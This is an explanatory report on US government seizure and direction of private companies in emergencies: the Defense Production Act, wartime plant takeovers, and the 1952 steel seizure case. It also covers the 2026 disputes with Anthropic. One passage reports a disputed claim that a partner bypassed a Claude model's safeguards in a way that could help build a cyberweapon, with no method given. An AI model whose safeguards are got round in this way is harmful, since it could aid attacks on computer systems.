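# Government seizure and direction of private industry in national emergencies

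## What does it mean for a state to seize or direct a company?

Governments have often taken control of private industry during wars and other emergencies. They have run railways, closed mines, requisitioned ships and told factories whose orders to fill first. The best-known US law of this kind is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the president direct and finance private industry for national defense. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, a frontier AI company (one of the few that develop the most capable general-purpose models), in a dispute over what the military could do with its Claude models. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its two most capable models.

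People often use the word "nationalisation" in such disputes. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cautions that the term can hide about as much as it explains. A state can get much of what it wants from a company without owning any of it, and most of the legal powers in this field stop well short of ownership.

### The forms of control

The lightest form is a demand for information, which otherwise leaves the company to carry on as before. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, relied on the information-gathering title of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests.

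A priority order, which US rules call a rated order, requires a company to fill a government contract before its other orders. The Defense Production Act lets the president require that defense contracts "take priority over performance under any other contract or order". In 2007 the Pentagon gave its new mine-resistant trucks for Iraq the top rating, so suppliers of steel and tyres had to serve the truck builders before other customers.

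A compelled contract goes further, because it can force a company to serve a customer it doesn't want. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* cites the use of the DPA in 2001 to prop up PG&E, a California utility. Federal orders required gas suppliers that doubted PG&E's credit to keep selling to it.

Through allocation, the government decides who in a whole market receives scarce materials, services or facilities, and on what conditions. During the Second World War the War Production Board divided the country's steel, copper and aluminium among military and civilian programmes.

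The government can also order a company to stop work. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that the second Trump administration tried to halt construction of offshore wind farms on national security grounds, and that five courts blocked it. The same administration has also used its energy emergency to keep coal plants from retiring.

In a requisition, the government takes particular goods or property for public use and pays for them. In August 1917, a federal shipping agency requisitioned the large steel ships under construction in American yards, many of which were being built for British owners.

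When a government seizes a company, it takes possession of the whole business and runs it, usually temporarily, while the owners keep legal title. President Wilson's government took over the US railways in December 1917 and returned them in March 1920. Nationalisation makes the state the lasting owner, as when Britain nationalised its coal mines in 1947.

| Form | Who holds title | Who manages | Who pays | When it ends |
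| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand for information | Company | Company | Company bears the cost of reporting | When the company has reported, or the government drops the demand |
| Priority order | Company, until it delivers the goods | Company | Government or its contractor pays the contract price; other customers wait | On delivery |
| Compelled contract | Company, until it delivers the goods | Company | The buyer pays the contract price | When the company has performed |
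| Allocation | Company | Company, within government quotas | Buyers pay sellers as usual | When the government lifts the controls |
| Order to stop | Company | Company, minus the forbidden activity | Company bears the loss, unless a court awards compensation | When the government relents or a court blocks the order |
| Requisition | Government, or the owner if the government takes only the use | Government, for the things taken | Government | On return of the property; never, if the government took title |
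| Seizure | The owners | Government, often through the existing managers | Government owes the owners for the period of control | On hand-back |
| Nationalisation | The state | Managers whom the state appoints | The state usually compensates the former owners | Only if the state sells |

The list runs only roughly from mild to strong, because an order to stop can ruin a company faster than a seizure that leaves the old managers, staff and customers in place.

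Part-ownership fits none of the rows well. The US government now holds equity stakes in 40 companies, which *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) describes as bids for control with no exit strategy. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving a US sovereign wealth fund half the shares of the big AI companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A stake of that size would come close to nationalisation, even though officials would not need to issue the companies any orders.

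### Where a president's power comes from

An American president needs legal authority for any of these orders, either from a statute or from the Constitution itself. Lawyers call authority that comes directly from the Constitution inherent power, and its extent has long been disputed. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019) sets out the two classic positions. Theodore Roosevelt held that a president may do whatever the nation needs unless the Constitution or a law forbids it. His successor, William Howard Taft, answered that every exercise of power must trace back to a specific grant, and that a president has no "undefined residuum of power" to use in the public interest.

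The courts have leaned towards Taft's view on the control of private business. In 1952 the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's claim of inherent power to seize the steel mills. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the Court decided in February 2026, the government conceded that a president has no inherent authority to impose tariffs in peacetime and relied entirely on a statute.

So the wording of statutes usually decides the matter. Some emergency laws can be used at any time. The Congressional Research Service puts the DPA in this group, although Congress has to keep renewing it. Others take effect only when the president declares a national emergency. Before 1976 no general law governed these declarations, and they tended to accumulate. In 1973 a Senate committee found four emergencies still in force, the oldest declared by Franklin Roosevelt in March 1933, and some 470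 provisions of law that gave the executive extraordinary powers. Roosevelt's 1933 proclamation had closed the country's banks on what the Congressional Research Service calls "somewhat questionable" authority, and Congress passed a law to support it three days later.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was the committee's remedy. Its text, in U.S. Code's *National Emergencies* (2009), lays down a procedure:

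- The president declares the emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress at once and publishes it.
- The president names the provisions of law that the government will use. Until then officials may not exercise any emergency power. George W. Bush's declaration after the attacks of September 2001, for instance, named nine sections of law, all from the titles on the armed forces and the Coast Guard.
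- The emergency lapses after a year unless the president gives notice, in the 90 days before the anniversary, that it will continue.
- Congress can end it earlier by joint resolution, and each house must meet every six months to consider a vote on doing so.

A declaration under the Act lets the president use only powers that Congress has already written into other statutes, each with its own limits. President Trump, for example, declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on foreign economic threats. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the 1977 law does not include a power to impose tariffs, even in a declared emergency.

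This still leaves a president a lot of room to act. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, lists 150 powers that a declaration can make available, according to Michigan Public (2025). Diamond writes that nearly 100 provisions require only the declaration, and courts often leave it to politicians to decide whether an emergency really exists. One such provision is in the DPA, where Trump's energy emergency allowed a waiver of limits on how the president may direct investment in domestic industry. Congress's own check has also weakened. Under the original Act, the two houses could end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck down that kind of arrangement in 1983, and a president can now veto the resolution, so in practice Congress needs two-thirds of each house.

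### How a company challenges an order

A company that believes an order is unlawful normally sues the officials who carry it out and asks for an injunction, a court order that forbids them to enforce it. Because a full case can take years, courts can grant two kinds of temporary relief sooner. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and it generally lasts up to 14 days, with one extension. A preliminary injunction follows a hearing and lasts until the court decides the case. To get this injunction, the company must show that it is likely to win, that it will otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour it.

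The condition about harm matters a great deal here. A manufacturer whose plant the government runs for three months can calculate its losses and bill the government later, so a judge has a reason to let the seizure go ahead. But if an AI company has to hand over a copy of its model, payment can't undo that. The government can reply that delay in a real emergency also does irreversible damage. Judges take that argument seriously, but they still ruled against the government in the wind farm cases.

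A company can also be right about the law and still lose because it sued in the wrong court. In the tariff litigation, two small businesses won a preliminary injunction from a federal district court in Washington. The Supreme Court agreed with their reading of the statute but threw out their case because the Court of International Trade had exclusive jurisdiction.

A company that obeys the order, or fails to get an injunction, can still sue for just compensation afterwards, usually in the Court of Federal Claims, by arguing that the government has taken its property. It can also decide not to contest the order. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) recounts that Anthropic chose to cooperate over the June 2026 order and did not challenge it in court.

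### What there is to take in a frontier AI company

A state might want an AI company's assets so it can use them, deny them to others, or stop something dangerous. A government can take control of some of these assets much more fully than others.

**Model weights** are the billions of learned numbers that make up a trained model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. A government with its own copy could use the model without following the company's usage policy, which forbids certain uses. It might also want to keep the weights from a foreign power or have a dangerous model deleted. Weights fit awkwardly into the old categories because the state can take a copy while the company keeps everything it had. They also become outdated quickly. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an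 essay by jhallard, an engineer who spent a few years at such a company, estimates that a model obtained under compulsion would fall behind the best closed models within a quarter.

**Chips and data centres** look most like the factories of earlier emergencies. A state could use them for its own work, hand them to a company it prefers, or switch them off to halt the training of a model. But the AI company often does not own them. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* describes Anthropic's computing as deliberately spread across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and other providers, and adds that contracted capacity does not necessarily have power and permits. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a reading of the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. SpaceX alone charges $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two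 data-centre clusters, under an agreement that runs to May 2029, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Ownership can be even more indirect. *Anthropic's S-1*, by the investment site Augment, reports a debt deal of about $36 billion in which a separate company buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. An order that reached only Anthropic's own property would therefore miss much of the hardware, but a government that wanted to stop Anthropic could send its order to the hardware's owners.

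**Source code and data** include the training programs, the datasets, the tests and the details of a model's design. A state, or a rival company it favoured, could use these to build the next model as well as run the present one. A government might also want to keep them out of foreign hands. They are easy to copy, but jhallard doubts that they transfer well, since methods developed for one company's models may not suit another's.

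**Staff knowledge** cannot be seized by order. jhallard argues that a steel mill follows a known recipe, while much of the work at a frontier AI company depends on judgement that nobody has written down, and the people who have it can resign. A government can install new directors, but it cannot make researchers try hard. It can more easily deny their knowledge to others, or lose it by accident. Rozenshtein notes that an export control on model weights would bar many of Anthropic's own foreign employees from the models, perhaps including those best able to fix the problem that worried the government. AI companies are also automating their own research, which jhallard concedes may reduce the staff's bargaining power.

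**Control of access** is the power to decide who may use a running model. Customers use Anthropic's models over the internet, while the weights stay on servers the company controls. The company can therefore cut anyone off, and a government can do the same by directing the company. The Commerce Department used this power on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including those employed by the company. Because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, within hours it shut off both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone.

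The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in statute.

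The models were unavailable for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), except that vetted users had limited access to Mythos 5 from 26 June. When the controls were lifted, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). The government had not taken any property or installed a manager at the company.

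## How did wartime takeovers of plants and railways work?

Between the Civil War and the Korean War, American presidents seized railways, telegraph lines, coal mines and dozens of factories. They usually did so to end a strike or to make an employer obey a government ruling on a labour dispute, and they gave the business back afterwards. Congress had usually authorised the takeover by statute, but a few times the president acted before it had done so.

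### Railways, telegraphs and a revolver factory

In April 1861, Confederate sympathisers destroyed rail and telegraph links between Washington and the North. The Secretary of War put Thomas A. Scott in charge of the lines to Annapolis, and troops guarded them. A table of seizures that Justice Felix Frankfurter attached to a 1952 Supreme Court opinion lists the legal authority for this one as "None". Congress supplied that authority in January 1862 with an act that let President Lincoln take over railways and telegraphs when public safety required it. The War Department took the telegraph lines in February and the railways in May. It censored messages and moved troops and supplies ahead of ordinary traffic. It kept the railways until August 1865.

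By the First World War, Congress had begun to grant such powers in advance. A clause in the Army's funding law of August 1916 let the president take over any transport system in time of war. Wilson used it in December 1917, when freight was backed up and the railways were having labour trouble. His Treasury Secretary, William McAdoo, ran the competing lines as one system, raised wages and changed operating practices. The Federal Control Act of March 1918 then promised each company a yearly payment based on its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The payments ran until the railways were handed back in 1920.

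In July 1918 Congress passed a separate resolution for the telegraph and telephone systems. Wilson put the Post Office in charge of them, and Congress ended the arrangement a year later.

The War Department often wanted a factory only for its building. It took a carpet mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, for a cartridge company, and a tea company's premises in Hoboken for Remington, the arms maker. In Bridgeport, Connecticut, the Liberty Ordnance Company had run short of money and failed to deliver its 75mm guns, so the department gave the plant to the American Can Company to run.

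The seizure of Smith & Wesson looks more like later ones. In 1918 the revolver maker rejected a ruling by the wartime labour board on its workers' right to organise, and the War Department took over its plant in Springfield, Massachusetts. Attorney General Francis Biddle told Congress in 1944 that no statute had covered the seizure, which would make it a precedent for inherent presidential power. Frankfurter answered in his Supreme Court opinion that the officers who took the plant had believed they were acting under a statute. He concluded that Wilson acted, or at least purported to act, under authority from Congress in all eleven of his industrial seizures.

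Frankfurter counted at least 16 statutes since 1916 that allowed some kind of seizure, and every one had limits. A 1917 law on food and fuel, for instance, let the president take over a coal dealer's business, but only if the dealer ignored official prices, ran the business inefficiently or harmed the public interest.

### Seizures before Pearl Harbor

Congress passed the main seizure statute of the Second World War more than a year before the United States entered it. Section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act of September 1940, the law that introduced the peacetime draft, let the government place compulsory orders with any plant that could make war supplies. If the owner refused to fill an order, or to put it ahead of other work, the president could take immediate possession of the plant but had to pay fair compensation.

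The law dealt with uncooperative owners, but most of the trouble in 1941 came from strikes. In June, workers walked out at North American Aviation's aircraft plant in Inglewood, California. On 9 June, six months before the United States entered the war, Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of War to take over the plant and produce the aircraft it owed the government. He cited his powers under "the Constitution and laws of the United States" and his position as commander in chief. The strikers went back to work, and the Army left after about three weeks.

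In October the Army took over Air Associates, a small maker of aircraft parts whose management had fought its union all summer and ignored the federal mediation board. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959), an official Army history, describes what followed in detail, drawing heavily on a longer account by John Ohly that was later published as *Industrialists in olive drab*. Production soon returned to normal, but the labour dispute took longer to settle. Negotiations could resume only after the War Department pressed the company's directors into replacing their managers. The union and the company signed a contract on 26 December, and the Army left three days later. Within three months the company had fallen behind on production again, and it recovered only when the old managers regained control.

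Sources disagree about the legal basis for these early seizures. Fairchild and Grossman trace it to the 1940 Act. Frankfurter, writing in 1952, found that existing law had sanctioned only three of the twelve seizures Roosevelt made before June 1943. Six more came after Congress had declared war. The other three, all between June and December 1941, took place without statutory authority or a declared war, and he thought they were too few and too brief to establish a presidential power. His reading fits the wording of section 9 of the Act better, at least for North American, where the workers had stopped production and the owner had not refused an order.

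### The coal mines and the 1943 Act

Walkouts by coal miners led Congress to pass a law that did cover strikes. On 1 May 1943, with about half a million miners on strike, Roosevelt ordered Interior Secretary Harold Ickes to take over the mines. The mines were now effectively the government's, but the miners walked out twice more in June. On 25 June, Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act, also known as the Smith–Connally Act, over Roosevelt's veto.

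The Act (Congress, 1943) extended section 9 to any plant, mine or facility that could produce things useful to the war. Before seizing one, the president had to investigate and then proclaim three findings: that a strike or other labour disturbance had interrupted work, that the interruption would unduly delay the war effort, and that seizure was necessary to keep the facility running. The government had to return the property within 60 days of restoring its earlier productive efficiency. Anyone who encouraged or funded a strike at a seized plant could go to prison for a year, but individual workers could still quit.

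The Smith–Connally Act also required unions to give notice of a dispute in war industry and keep working for 30 days, after which the government would hold a secret ballot on whether to strike. A writer for the CIO, one of the two big union federations, complained that this "encouraged strikes by outlining the conditions under which they could be called", according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. Roosevelt's conservative critics thought the law gave him too much power.

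Truman relied on the same Act when he took the soft-coal mines in May 1946, after the fighting had ended but before the Act expired. Within about a week his Interior Secretary, Julius Krug, had signed a contract with the miners' leader, John L. Lewis, that gave the miners a welfare fund the mine owners had refused. When the miners struck again in November, the government went to court. The Supreme Court held in 1947 that the usual ban on injunctions in labour disputes did not apply because the government was the miners' employer, and it upheld contempt findings against Lewis and the union. The government kept the mines until the end of June 1947.

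### Montgomery Ward, 1944–45

The most disputed seizure of the war was that of Montgomery Ward, a retailer with 78,000 employees that sold clothes, tools and farm supplies by mail and through 600 stores. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) reports that American farmers bought a fifth of their manufactured products from the company. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested both unions and the New Deal.

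In 1942 the National War Labor Board, the federal agency that settled wartime labour disputes, told Ward to accept a contract with the union at its Chicago warehouse. Avery refused until President Roosevelt personally ordered him to, then signed under protest. The next year he refused to renew the contract. He argued that the union no longer represented most of the workers, and his lawyers added that a mail-order business had too little to do with the war to fall under the board's jurisdiction. The workers struck on 12 April 1944.

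Biddle gave Roosevelt a legal opinion on 22 April. He noted that Ward had asked for and received tens of thousands of priority ratings for scarce goods on the ground that it was essential to the war economy, and he concluded that the 1943 Act covered the company. He also argued that the president's constitutional powers alone would justify the seizure in wartime. Three days later Roosevelt signed an order sending in the Commerce Department. In it he made the findings the Act required and also cited the Constitution.

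Officials arrived at the Chicago headquarters on 26 April with a Justice Department lawyer, and a marshal, eight deputies and nearly four dozen soldiers joined them later. Avery would not cooperate, and the next morning he refused to leave, so Biddle told the soldiers to remove him. Avery insulted Biddle with the words "You New Dealer!", and the soldiers carried him out of the building with his arms folded. A news photographer photographed this.

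The photograph did not help the government. A Gallup poll found that about 60 per cent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake, and Avery kept managing much of the company by telephone. The workers voted again for their union, and Commerce Secretary Jesse Jones returned the business on 9 May, according to the American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018). Less than two weeks later, the President authorised the War Department to seize a separate Ward factory, the Hummer plant in Springfield, Illinois.

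Avery still refused to sign a contract on the board's terms. After a strike in Detroit that December, Roosevelt ordered a second, larger seizure, which covered operations in nine cities. In a statement in the American Presidency Project, he said one reason was that workers in critical war plants might strike in sympathy. The War Department tried hard to avoid the job because it did not want to run a mail-order business and feared for the Army's reputation. But the Commerce Department had done so badly in the spring that nobody else seemed able to take it on. The Army moved in on 28 December. It had to impound the company's records, dismiss store managers and take over further sites that had no part in the dispute.

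This time the government itself sued the company and sixteen of its officers, asking for a declaration that the seizure was lawful. In early 1945, District Judge Sullivan ruled against the government on both statutory and constitutional grounds (*United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co*, 1945). He let the Army stay during the appeal, but for months it did little to carry out the board's orders because it feared harming the government's case.

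The appeal was mainly about whether Ward's business counted as "production." The 1943 Act covered facilities equipped for the production of useful articles, and Ward mostly sold and shipped what others had made. In June 1945 a divided appeals court reversed the ruling, holding in an opinion by Judge Evans (1945) that production included handling and transporting goods. The majority did not need to decide whether the president could have acted without a statute, although Waxman and Weitzman note that it made some sympathetic remarks on the point.

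Ward asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government returned the properties at 11:59 p.m. on 18 October 1945, the day before it filed its reply. On 5 November, in *Montgomery Ward & Co., Inc. v. U.S* (1945), the Supreme Court vacated the appeal judgment and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, because the return of the properties had left nothing to decide. Ward had spent almost ten months under government control without a final ruling on whether the seizure was legal. Any owner who contests a temporary seizure runs the same risk, since the government can end the seizure before the courts finally decide the case.

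### Running a seized business

A takeover began with an executive order. In a typical one, *Executive Order 9505*, Roosevelt (1944) found that the products of Cudahy Brothers, a Wisconsin meat company, were useful to the war, that a labour disturbance threatened to interrupt work, and that the War Department should take possession of the plant. An officer then went to the plant to represent the department. At Air Associates, a colonel from the Army Air Forces' procurement office arrived the morning after the order.

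The officer's first job was to find out whether the managers would cooperate. Fairchild and Grossman say that the managers did in most seizures, and the company then ran the plant as the Army's agent. Its executives went on giving its workers the same instructions as before. Disturbing them as little as possible was something of an aim in itself, and Blackman's *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes* devotes a chapter to it.

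If the managers refused to cooperate, the Army had to find another way to run the plant. At Air Associates it could pressure the directors to appoint someone else. That wouldn't work at S. A. Woods, a Boston company that made artillery shells, because its president and vice-president held a controlling interest. When Woods rejected a War Labor Board ruling in August 1942, the Army seized the plants and then hired the Murray Company of Texas, which made cotton-processing machinery, to run them. Murray stayed for the rest of the war. The Army never used an outside company in this way again, and at Montgomery Ward it put in its own people.

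Wages were harder. Under the 1943 Act the government had to keep the terms of employment already in force at a plant, and only the War Labor Board could change them, with the president's approval. But the Army had often seized the plant because the employer had rejected new terms from the board. The Army therefore had to work out what the board's orders meant for each workshop. Many of the orders were vague because the board had assumed that the two sides would settle the details between themselves. At Ward, the Army consulted three federal bodies before it gave the union the individual wage rates it wanted to see.

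Managers and unions both tried to use the Army to their advantage. Some managers saw a chance to punish strike leaders or weaken the union, while unions hoped to get rid of unfriendly supervisors and win old grievances. In some plants, the Army made managers get its approval for serious disciplinary action during the first tense days.

Some seized plants kept using the company's money, while others ran on public funds, which created legal problems. At Woods, government lawyers doubted whether the government could spend federal money on back pay the company had already agreed to, or apply union membership rules to people on a federal payroll. At Ward, uncertainty over who was entitled to the company's revenues slowed the whole operation even after the government had won its appeal. Owners later took their claims for compensation to the courts.

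Before leaving a plant, the Army tried to settle outstanding grievances, hand over union dues and get a contract signed. Its labour specialists advised withdrawing at the end of a shift if the plant was running on government money, presumably because that made the payroll easier to divide. The Army could leave mid-shift if the plant was using company money.

### How often production came back

Waxman and Weitzman count more than four dozen seizures in labour disputes during the Second World War. The Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 28 seizures by Truman between April 1945 and August 1946, including the railways and the meat packers. Some of these are also in Waxman and Weitzman's count. Earlier takeovers had more varied causes, but according to the ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952*, most seizures in the first half of the century arose from labour disputes that might affect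 military goods or energy. They lasted from a couple of weeks to three years.

| Business | Government control | Who ran it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North American Aviation | June–July 1941 | Existing managers, under an Army officer | Strike ended and production resumed |
| Air Associates | October–December 1941 | The Army, then new managers | Production recovered, then fell behind again after the Army left |
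| S. A. Woods | August 1942–August 1945 | The Murray Company | Production had not stopped |
| Salem leather tanneries | November–December 1943 | Existing managers | 82 per cent of workers came back on the first day |
| Montgomery Ward, first seizure | April–May 1944 | Commerce Department | Union won a new election, but Avery still refused its terms |
| Montgomery Ward, second seizure | December 1944–October 1945 | The Army, which dismissed managers | Most union demands in force by the end |
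| Soft-coal mines | May 1946–June 1947 | Interior Department, through existing managers | Work resumed, then stopped again in November |

Seizure was less successful at maintaining production than Fairchild and Grossman claim when they call it "an unqualified success". Their book is the Army's own history and deals mainly with plants the Army ran, whereas the coal miners struck repeatedly under the Interior Department. The case of Air Associates shows that the benefit could disappear soon after the government left. Fairchild and Grossman themselves say that a seizure enforced labour policy only while it lasted.

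Several of the later seizures were meant to preserve a wartime bargain rather than to maintain output. Unions had given up strikes, and both they and employers had agreed to accept the board's decisions. The board could not enforce those decisions itself, so it needed the threat of seizure. Woods was in full production when the Army arrived, and the board had promised the union that it would enforce its ruling. The Salem tanneries processed leather for pocketbooks and other civilian goods. An official in the War Department's labour branch admitted in an internal memo that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such".

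This also made the legal limits easier to stretch. The Army stopped needing shells from Woods well before the war ended and could buy them more cheaply elsewhere. But it kept ordering them, partly because the Murray Company would not make the woodworking machinery the lumber industry needed unless it also got the more profitable shell contracts. The government held Woods for more than two years after Congress had passed the 60-day rule.

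Where seizure did get people back to work quickly, other conditions helped a good deal. The plant was intact and the managers were usually willing to cooperate. Strikers could tell themselves that they now worked for the government, which was likely to give them what the board had ordered. They also knew they might be drafted if they stayed out. During a 1944 transport strike in Philadelphia, the government told draft boards to reclassify the strikers for immediate induction. Afterwards, the Army referred four of the leaders to the draft authorities, who ordered two of them to report.

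The president's power to seize plants under the 1943 Act ended on 31 December 1946, when Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities, and the power to keep running them ended six months later. In 1947 Congress considered but decided against a new seizure power for strikes that endangered the nation's health or safety.

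## Why did Truman seize the steel mills, and why did he lose?

In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to stop a strike, although Congress had decided five years earlier not to give presidents a general power to do so. The steel companies sued. Less than eight weeks after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled that he had acted unlawfully.

### The dispute over wages and prices

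North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and Truman sent American troops without asking Congress to declare war. In September Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which at that time also let the government control wages and prices. Inflation rose sharply after China entered the war. Truman declared a national emergency in December, and the government imposed general wage and price controls in January 1951.

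The Office of Price Stabilization ruled on prices and the Wage Stabilization Board on wages. The government deliberately kept the two decisions separate, so a company that raised wages had no automatic right to raise its prices. Otherwise, higher wages would have led to higher prices, which would have led to further wage increases.

Steelworkers had not had a pay rise since December 1950. The United Steelworkers wanted another 35 cents an hour in its 1952 contract, and the companies offered nothing. Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board on 22 December, and the union put off its strike while the board held hearings. On 20 March the board recommended a general increase, which Truman's *Radio and Television Address to the American People* (1952) put at an average of 13¼ cents an hour over the year, with a further 2½ cents the following January. The usual estimate for the whole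 package, including holidays, Sunday pay and other benefits, was 26 cents. The board also proposed requiring steelworkers to join the union. All the board's industry members voted against the report, but the union accepted it.

The companies replied that they would need to charge $12 more for each ton of steel. Truman thought this outrageous. By his figures they were already making $19.50 a ton, and the board's package would cost them $4 or $5. They could pay for it out of profits and still earn far more than the average of about $11 they had made in the three years before the war. Ellis Arnall, who ran the Office of Price Stabilization, told the Senate that under his rules an industry qualified for a price increase only if its earnings fell below a minimum. For steel the minimum was $936 million a year, and the industry had earned $1,918 million in 1951.

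The companies also had an argument, since one arm of the government was pressing them to raise wages while another stopped them from raising prices to cover the cost. Charles E. Wilson, the head of defence mobilisation, wanted to allow a price rise too, and he resigned when Truman would not back him. The government and the companies were closer on price than their speeches suggested. On 3 April Arnall secretly offered an increase of $4.50 a ton, but the companies held out for at least $5.50. Talks with the union collapsed the next day, and the union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

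### Executive Order 10340

Truman signed the order at 9:50 p.m. on 8 April and went on radio and television 40 minutes later to say that the country had no stockpile of the kinds of steel it needed for defence. If the mills stopped, he said, factories would have to stop making the shells and bombs going directly to soldiers in Korea.

*Executive Order 10340* (Truman Library) directed Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of the listed companies' plants, as far as he thought necessary, and to operate them. The companies ranged from United States Steel to small makers of special alloys. Truman claimed authority with the same general formula Roosevelt had used at North American Aviation, without naming a statute.

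Very little changed at the mills. Sawyer appointed each company's president as "operating manager" for the government. The companies kept collecting their revenues and could still pay dividends. The mills had to fly the American flag and the government kept a separate set of books, according to Korman's primer *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which draws heavily on Maeva Marcus's history *Truman and the Steel Seizure Case*.

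The companies worried much more about a clause that let Sawyer set the terms of employment. He could grant the wage rise they had refused, with no promise of higher prices. Truman hoped this threat would make them settle quickly. Because Sawyer could raise wages, the union preferred a seizure to a court order that would have kept its members at work on their old pay. It called off the strike.

Truman reported to Congress the next morning. He called government operation of the mills "thoroughly distasteful" and invited Congress to choose another course or pass a law setting terms for the operation (Truman Library, 1952). When senators proposed to stop him from spending public money on running the mills, he objected in his *Letter to the President of the Senate* (Truman, 1952). Congress neither approved nor ended the seizure.

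### The laws Truman passed over

Truman had at least three statutes to consider. The obvious one was the Taft–Hartley Act, a labour law Congress had passed over his veto in 1947. Under the act, a president facing a strike that endangers the nation can appoint a board of inquiry and, once it has reported on the facts, ask a court to forbid the strike for up to 80 days. If the dispute is still unsettled, the workers vote on the employers' last offer and are free to walk out. The seizure power that Congress rejected in 1947 was a proposed amendment to this scheme.

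Truman said that a board would need a week or two to report, and that the mills would be shut in the meantime. The union had already voluntarily waited 99 days, longer than a court could have ordered. An injunction would also have frozen wages that the government's own board had found too low, and the companies would have had no reason to bargain. He later added that a similar injunction had failed to get coal miners back to work in 1950.

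His point about fairness was serious, but his point about time is weaker because the Act covers threatened strikes as well as actual ones. Truman had known since December that a strike was likely and could have appointed a board while the union was still waiting. Korman writes that Truman and his staff never seriously considered using the Act.

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, much like section 9 of the 1940 draft law, let the government take over a plant that failed to fill a compulsory order. But the government bought hardly any steel directly. It bought tanks and shells from companies that bought the steel, so it had no orders of its own for the mills to refuse. Justice Department lawyers also doubted that a failure caused by a strike would count, since the section did not mention strikes.

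The third law was the Defense Production Act, which in 1952 still had a second title, on requisition. To take land and buildings against the owner's wishes, the government had to start condemnation proceedings in court. Its lawyers told the Supreme Court that this procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

Truman could also have asked Congress for a new law before the strike date, but he thought it would act too slowly. Most of his advisers favoured relying on inherent power. He told his staff that "the President has the power to keep the country from going to hell".

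### The hearing before Judge Pine

Lawyers for two steel companies reached a federal judge's house in Washington 27 minutes after the broadcast ended. Another judge, Alexander Holtzoff, held a hearing the next day and refused to grant them a temporary restraining order. He was reluctant to nullify an act of the president and thought the threat of immediate harm was too remote. The companies then asked for preliminary injunctions, and the case passed to Judge David Pine.

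Both sides expected Pine to focus on whether the companies had suffered the kind of harm that justifies an injunction. United States Steel asked him only to stop Sawyer from changing pay and conditions. Pine kept asking for an argument about the president's constitutional power, and Charles Tuttle, counsel for Armco Steel, finally gave him one.

Holmes Baldridge, the assistant attorney general defending the seizure, then badly hurt Truman's case. *The Steel Seizure Case and Inherent Presidential Power* (Adler, 2002) reprints part of the hearing. Pine asked whether a president's power was unlimited if the emergency was great enough. Baldridge answered, "I suppose if you carry it to its logical conclusion, that is true". He agreed that the president alone decided whether an emergency existed and that courts could not review the decision. He named only two limits, elections and impeachment.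 When Pine suggested that this was an argument from expediency, Baldridge called it "expediency backed by power".

The administration had not wanted to go this far, and Truman soon released a letter acknowledging that the Constitution limited his power. But he had not helped his case earlier in April, when a journalist asked whether he could also seize newspapers and radio stations. Truman replied that in similar circumstances a president had to do whatever he believed was best for the country.

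On 29 April 1952, Pine ruled in the United States District Court for the District of Columbia's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor any statute authorized the seizure. The government had cited earlier seizures that presidents had made without a statute. Pine answered that nobody had challenged those in court, and that repeating an unlawful act did not make it lawful. He said the claim that courts cannot restrain a president did not apply, because the companies had sued Sawyer, not Truman.

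The government also argued that the companies needed no injunction because they could sue for their losses afterwards. Pine thought they might recover nothing. Under earlier decisions, when an official takes property without authority from Congress, the taking is not an act of the government, so the owner cannot claim payment as if the government had bought the property. On that view, the companies had a greater need for an injunction if the seizure was clearly unlawful.

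Pine then weighed the harm on each side. He noted that Truman had not yet tried the Taft–Hartley Act, and he refused to assume that Congress would fail to act in a real disaster. He wrote that even a strike "with all its awful results" would injure the public less than a court's acceptance of unlimited executive power. He granted injunctions to every company except United States Steel, which had asked for a narrower order.

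### A settlement that fell through

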